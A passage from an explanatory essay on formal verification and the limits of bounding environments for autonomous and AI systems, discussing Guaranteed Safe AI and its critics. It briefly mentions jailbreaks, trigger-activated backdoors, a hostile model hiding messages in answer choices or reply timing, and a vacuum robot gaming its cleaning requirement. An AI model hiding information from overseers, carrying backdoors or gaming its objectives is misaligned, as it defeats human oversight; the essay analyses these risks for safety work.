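| GSN | shows which claims depend on it | answer reviewers who challenge it |
| UL 4600 | excludes situations the safety case would otherwise have to cover | measure whether the safety case still holds in use |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | binds the deployer through the instructions | reduce foreseeable misuse by design where feasible, and monitor performance |
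| FDA | helps define the use that the manufacturer must support with evidence | add warnings if required and report serious harm; monitoring of inputs is mostly a recommendation |

Responsibility can still be unclear when everyone has followed the written rules. Suppose the clerk enters the standard placeholder date for the unconscious teenager, the age check accepts it as designed, and the model rates the patient as an adult. The company could have foreseen placeholder dates and made the check reject them. The hospital controlled the registration desk and could have marked the age as unknown. Under the AI Act, an authority could reasonably question the company about foreseeable misuse and the hospital about its input data.

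## Where can the deployment environment not be bounded, and what can be claimed there?

The triage company could write "adults only" in its manual because it knew that age mattered and what the limit was. For some systems, nobody can write such a restriction. Engineers can bound an environment for a particular guarantee if they can describe a set of behaviours wide enough to include everything the environment will do and narrow enough that the guarantee holds for all of them. If no description meets both conditions, they have to change what they claim about the system.

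### Unknown values, unknown behaviour and unknown things

Seshia separates three kinds of uncertainty about an environment. The autonomous car in his example, which passes five slower cars in the next lane, could face all of them:

| Kind | What engineers lack | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | some values in a model that is otherwise complete | the braking distance, which is 24 to 48 metres depending on the road surface |
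| Dynamics | the rules by which known variables change | when and how sharply the five drivers will steer |
| Variables | a complete list of what is there | a cyclist hidden behind one of the cars |

Unknown parameters are the easiest to handle, because engineers can estimate the value or assume the worst one. A proof that assumes the car needs 48 metres to stop holds for every surface in the range, though the car will drive more cautiously than necessary on a good road.

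Unknown dynamics are harder to bound. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes an underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and cables. Ocean currents push it off course, it has no satellite navigation, and its sonar readings arrive slowly. Its engineers therefore calculate during the mission which positions it could reach next. This works because they know which variables to track, even if they can't predict their values.

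With unknown variables, engineers can't even state a limit, because a limit has to apply to some quantity and nobody has named the quantity.

### A computer's caches and a city street

Seshia and colleagues contrast city traffic with cache coherence protocols, a traditional success of formal verification. The processors in a computer keep private copies of data in caches, and a protocol must stop one processor from using an old copy after another has changed the value.

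Take two caches and a single value. Each copy is either invalid, shared or modified. Of the nine combinations, three are forbidden: both copies modified, or one modified while the other is still shared. The protocol handles one request at a time and follows two rules:

1. A processor that reads without a valid copy receives a shared one, and if the other copy was modified, it becomes shared too.
2. A processor that writes receives a modified copy, and the other copy becomes invalid.

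If both copies start out invalid, these rules can lead to only six combinations, none of which is forbidden. A program can affect the protocol only by reading and writing, and the proof covers every sequence of reads and writes, so it needs no restriction on what the programs do.

If engineers model a city street so that pedestrians can appear anywhere at any moment and vehicles can do anything, the verifier will find a possible collision for every car, even a parked one, because another vehicle can drive into it. The verifier will therefore reject all driving software, so its result can't be used to tell good software from bad.

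Engineers can make the model stricter. Suppose pedestrians can step out only from behind parked vans, and never less than 5 metres ahead of the car. If the car brakes at 5 metres per second squared and reacts instantly, it can drive at up to 25 kilometres an hour and still stop in time. If pedestrians can step out 1 metre ahead, the limit falls to 11 kilometres an hour. Most of the collisions the verifier reports at higher speeds would never happen, because people rarely walk out like that. But some do, and engineers have no rule for deciding which reported collisions to ignore.

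### Where the bounds give way

A list of variables may be incomplete. A team that models cars, cyclists and pedestrians may forget a mattress falling off a lorry. The team can add a category for "any other object", but if it lets those objects move in any way, the spurious collisions return.

Adversaries create a different problem because they can choose their inputs after studying the limits. Suppose a model misbehaves on one input in ten million. A million random tests would have about a 90 percent chance of missing the fault, and an ordinary user would hardly ever trigger it, but an attacker who finds the input can send it every time. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) points out that users found ways around ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation. It also cites work on backdoors, which are hidden faults activated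 by a trigger. These can be cryptographically hard to detect for anyone who doesn't know the trigger.

The environment may also change because the system is in it. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, an autonomous car drives a million miles without needing its test driver, which suggests a failure rate below one in a million miles. (This is weak evidence even if nothing changes, because a car that failed once per million miles on average would still have a 37 percent chance of completing the test without a failure.) Other drivers may then get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them. The test result was correct for the earlier traffic but may no longer apply. Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI systems to create unprecedented situations, so they advise developers to assume that the inputs will shift.

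A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers set by training, gives up control over its inputs. Anyone can run a copy, choose every input, and leave out the developer's filters and monitors. They can also train the model further, which produces a different system from the one the developer tested. A licence can forbid certain uses, but the developer usually can't see whether people comply. A guarantee for such a model can't safely assume anything about its inputs, and it covers only unmodified copies.

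### Properties that can hold for every input

A guarantee that holds for every input, including unexpected ones, needs no input restriction. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that without a model of the world, such a guarantee can cover only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, whereas people often care about what the outputs cause.

| Property | Can it hold for every input? | Why |
|---|---|---|
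| The steering command is between −30 and 30 degrees | yes | a final step can clamp the command |
| No program overwrites another program's memory | yes | the operating system can check every access |
| A tiny change to a picture never changes its label | no, if the classifier uses more than one label | some pictures must lie next to a boundary |
| The car never hits anyone | no | it depends on where people are |

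The picture property, that a tiny change never alters the label, cannot hold for every picture. Tiny changes, made one pixel at a time, can turn a picture that the classifier labels "road" into one that it labels "field", and at least one of those changes must alter the label. However much verifiers improve, they can therefore prove the property only around chosen pictures.

Proofs about ordinary software can be much broader. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. Its developers checked it mathematically against a formal specification, which gives a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. Such a proof still assumes that the hardware works correctly.

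*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) uses the Perseverance Mars rover to show how much such a proof can leave out. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck to show that internal bugs would not make the landing software fail. The proof did not cover the landing itself, or even a broken transistor in the computer. According to figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20 percent of the risk. Perfect software would then reduce the failure rate from about 50 percent to about 40 percent.

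If a model's weights are open, a proof that covers all inputs would hold for any prompt, but further training could invalidate it. A clamp in the surrounding software is even easier to defeat, because the user can delete it.

### Claims about what the sensors detect

Engineers can also shrink the guarantee until the system can confirm it. Seshia does this when he replaces the requirement that the car never hits anything with one that covers only detected objects:

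G[0,τ] (dist(car, o) > 0 for every object o in ObjSens(t))

where G[0,τ] means "at every moment from now until τ seconds from now", and ObjSens(t) is the set of objects that the sensors detect at the current time t. In the example, τ is 2 seconds, the time he allows for stopping.

The laser sensor in the example covers the whole scene, so it detects every object. But if a cyclist were hidden behind another car, the car with the sensor could satisfy the new guarantee and still hit the cyclist.

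A more careful version treats every hidden area as if it might contain somebody, so the car slows down beside parked vans. Engineers still have to make an assumption about the environment, namely how fast a hidden person could emerge. But this is a better assumption than "there is nobody there", because human running speed has a known limit. The car also has to recognise which areas it can't see. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* similarly recommends, for the connections between components, that a perception component should report "unknown" when it lacks an observation or is too uncertain, instead of passing on its best guess as a fact.

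### Limits on the damage

Engineers who can't limit a system's inputs may still be able to limit its actions. A 20-kilogram robot whose motor can't drive it faster than half a metre per second carries at most 2.5 joules of kinetic energy on level ground, whatever its camera shows. Proving this requires a model of the robot and the floor, but not of the people in the building.

Farrell and colleagues describe the same idea in an inspection robot for nuclear plants. Its safety system runs alongside the control system but must be physically separate from it, so that a fault in the controller doesn't disable both. They also describe a drone for inspecting mines that retraces its path and lands if it loses its signal. Nobody has to predict why the signal might fail for this to work, but the way back must still be clear.

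Limiting a robot's force or speed only partly limits the harm it can cause. A slow robot can still press a switch that shuts down a pump, and a person who trips over the robot may be badly hurt. Engineers need to know enough about the surroundings to judge which small actions could have large effects, and in an open environment they may overlook one.

For a system that gives answers instead of moving things, the quantity to limit is information. A hostile model might hide a message in its choice between several correct answers. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Nora Ammann, suggests accepting an answer only with a proof that it is correct and that no other answer would be. The model can then only give that answer or decline, so it controls at most one bit of information per question. Over 20 questions, it could choose among about a million messages, far fewer than one free-form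 paragraph allows. But few questions have only one correct answer, and a letter to a customer can be written in many acceptable ways, so Ammann also suggests a looser version that puts an upper limit on the model's choice. A reader commented that a model could also leak information through the time it takes to reply.

Omohundro, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal with Dalrymple, would put the limit on the machines that an AI system might use. In a comment on Ammann's essay, he proposes a "gatekeeper" on DNA synthesis machines that allows only sequences on an approved list. The check is exact because the list specifies every permitted sequence. The gate would work even against a model with open weights, because it doesn't depend on who runs the model or what they type. It fails if somebody can tamper with the machine or find one without a gate, and it blocks useful new sequences until a safety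 board approves them.

### Acting correctly on what the system believes

Russell and colleagues suggest that one can also avoid modelling the real environment by verifying that the system acts correctly given the knowledge it has. The theorem then depends on the system's beliefs about the world rather than on the world itself.

Suppose a drone's decision program works with three beliefs, each true or false: there is a road below, the camera is working, and the battery is low. The requirement is that the drone never descends while it believes there is a road below. A verifier only has to check eight combinations of beliefs, because no environment can produce any others. If the detector misses a road at sunset, the drone may land on it without violating the theorem, since the drone didn't believe there was a road below.

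Such a theorem still helps to locate faults. If the decision program is proven correct, an accident must come from a false belief, a failure to carry out the decision, or a bad requirement. Trying to prove the theorem can also expose faults before anyone gets hurt. The Waymo car that drove into the flood in San Antonio had detected the water, so its belief was good enough, but its response was wrong. A verifier could have found this kind of fault if someone had specified that a car must stop in that situation.

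Writing such rules is difficult in itself. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that must clean up as much dirt as possible. It can meet this requirement by repeatedly emptying its container and cleaning up the same dirt. The fault lies in the requirement, not in the robot's model of its environment.

The method also requires engineers to be able to read the system's beliefs. They can do this for a program with three named variables, but may not be able to for a large neural network that turns images directly into steering commands. Dalrymple and colleagues make this objection to a rule that a chatbot must never give advice it believes to be harmful, because nobody has a reliable way to extract beliefs from a black-box model.

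### A probability in place of a proof

Instead of claiming that a failure is impossible, engineers can put a limit on its probability. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula. Suppose someone proves a property for n steps relative to a model of the world, and the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. The property then holds in the real world with a probability of at least

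(1 − ε)ⁿ

If a car's model takes ten steps per second and ε is one in a million, the result depends heavily on how long the car drives:

| Driving time | Steps | The property holds with a probability of at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 600 | 99.94% |
| 1 hour | 36,000 | 96.5% |
| 24 hours | 864,000 | 42% |

These are lower bounds, and the true probability may be much higher because many errors in the model are harmless. To raise the 24-hour bound to 99.9 percent, engineers would need an ε of about 1 in 860 million. If the steps were independent, supporting that figure with 95 percent confidence would take about eight years of continuous driving without an error. Successive steps are not independent, so the same amount of driving would provide weaker evidence.

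The value of ε is an assumption about the environment. It may be reasonable for wind or sensor noise, which engineers can measure, but it is meaningless against an attacker who looks for the steps where the model is wrong.

Where nobody can give a probability, Dalrymple and colleagues propose listing the possibilities without weighting them. They suggest this for people, whose behaviour is too complex for a model that is both accurate and readable. The world model would list things a person might do, and the verifier would have to check the property for each of them. This is sound if the list is large enough to include what people actually do, but a very large list may include cases, such as a pedestrian who can appear anywhere, that make the property impossible to prove.

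### The demand for a model of the world

Dalrymple and colleagues combine several of these responses in a proposal called Guaranteed Safe AI, in which a system comes with a quantitative guarantee. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, a world model predicts what the system's outputs will cause, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof, an upper bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that approaches such a bound with more computation.

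The world model has to cover all future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification. If feasible, it should also over-approximate them, that is, allow at least everything that can happen. Ammann's example is a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. The prediction is vague, but a proof can rely on it because it is true whether the temperature is 12 or 49.

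The proposal ranks world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked. For a delivery drone, the levels might look like this:

| Level | World model | For the drone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none; the assumptions are implicit in the training data | recordings of earlier flights |
| 1 | a learned black-box simulator | a network that predicts the next camera image |
| 2 | learned causal models that people can test | a learned model of wind, compared with textbook models |
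| 3 | causal models that experts have fully audited | the same model after engineers have checked every part |
| 4 | models proven to be sound simplifications of physical laws | a model of airflow derived from physics |
| 5 | none; the property must hold in every possible world | a limit on motor commands |

The difficult word in this demand is "relevant". Damm and Finkbeiner, whose work Seshia summarises, had already studied how far a world model must extend. They call the model's boundary its perimeter, and it contains the environment variables that engineers can model and restrict by assumptions. Whether a model is good enough depends on the requirement and on the strategies open to the system. Their test uses dominant strategies, which are roughly those that no other strategy would have outperformed in any situation.

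Suppose a car must pass a parked van without hitting anyone and reach its destination on time. If the model leaves out whether somebody is behind the van, neither speed is dominant. Driving fast fails if somebody is there, and driving slowly makes the car late if nobody is. Adding a roadside camera, and a variable for what it shows, makes it a dominant strategy to slow down only when somebody is there. The perimeter should therefore include this variable. The van's colour can stay outside the perimeter, because knowing it would not change what the car should do.

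The test tells engineers whether a variable is worth adding once they have thought of it. It can't find the falling mattress for them.

### Can anyone validate such a model?

Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that a proof about the physical world can at best cover a rough approximation of it for a short time. He also wrongly takes the proposal to promise a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé replies in a comment that the specification may allow a certain probability of harm, and the definition supports this reply. But Dickson's main objection still applies to a probabilistic guarantee, because the probability is also calculated from a model of the physical world.

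The argument is clearest for DNA. Dickson says that predicting whether a new virus harms people would require simulating the entire human body over years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Ammann replies that a safe answer needs far less precision. The check would compare every protein of the virus with every protein on the surface of human cells to see whether any pair could let the virus in. With 30 viral proteins and, say, 3,000 human ones, there would be 90,000 pairs. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, as expected from an over-approximation.

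This is a much better plan than simulating a body, but it works only if the list of human proteins is complete and someone can model each pair reliably. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds doubts that biology is close to meeting these conditions. He says that about 40 percent of the RNA in humans is unknown and that the calculations would require quantum chemistry. The check also covers only infection, so it would miss a toxin that harms people without infecting them. Omohundro's approved list avoids these problems because it requires no prediction about the human body, but it guarantees only that the machine follows the list.

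Dalrymple and colleagues give a more general reply to the claim that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI system must be able to predict the world to carry out complicated plans reliably, so if AI becomes dangerous by gaining this ability, sufficiently accurate world models are possible. Richens, Everitt and Abel support the first premise in *General agents need world models*. They prove that any agent that can generalise to multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that this model can be extracted from the agent's behaviour.

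The second step is weaker. An agent needs only one plan that works, so it can succeed with a model that is wrong about everything the plan doesn't involve. Its success therefore doesn't show that the model includes every dangerous possibility, as a safety proof requires. Average accuracy doesn't show this either. Li, Lee and colleagues note in *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* that a model can make harmless errors about visual details and also fail to predict one critical event, and that this failure can make a catastrophe inevitable.

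Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that in a world model those assumptions are at least explicit. They are right, and this is an advantage over a test whose assumptions nobody has written down. But explicit assumptions can still be false, and people may trust a mathematical guarantee more than its world model justifies.

Ammann quotes Tom Dietterich's objection that nobody can prove safety in an open world because this would require knowing exactly how much one doesn't know. In response, she proposes proving only that, for at least the next two time steps, the system will stay in states from which a simpler backup controller can bring it to safety. This leaves much less time for unknown events to interfere with the advanced controller. But the backup controller has to cope with the same open world for as long as it is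 in charge, so the objection now applies to it. Ammann's answer is convincing where the backup can reach a state that is safe under almost any conditions, such as a robot switching off its motors on level ground, but much less convincing for an aircraft over a city.

Ammann accepts that the approach is best for areas with a solid scientific understanding, such as power grids and supply chains, and a poor fit for chatbots or for outcomes that depend on what individual people do. In a comment on the essay, Hatfield-Dodds is frustrated that advocates point to closed, well-understood areas when they argue that the approach is feasible, but to advanced AI in general when they argue that it is important. He also calls the proposal "vaporware" and says that planning for monitors would be pointless if anyone really believed in the guarantee.

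The remark about monitors goes too far. The guarantee depends on the world model, and a monitor can show when observations contradict that model, so the two should be used together. His complaint about feasibility is harder to answer. Another commenter replied in early 2025 that the proposal was less than a year old and that the British research agency ARIA, among others, was funding projects to test it.

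Ammann expected AI tools to speed up the work, and pointed to rapid progress in automated theorem proving. Dickson agrees that AI can help with proofs but thinks the main difficulty is the models. Publications from 2026 suggest that this difficulty remains. Farrell and colleagues list modelling unpredictable physical environments among the main challenges for autonomous systems, and recommend verification during operation where no adequate model exists beforehand. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* warns that the link between observations and symbols is often incomplete in open environments, and that better perception alone can't remove the resulting uncertainty. It advises against treating a world model as unquestionable truth. It proposes formal proofs only for components whose correct behaviour engineers can specify, and testing, monitors and a verified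 safe controller for the rest.
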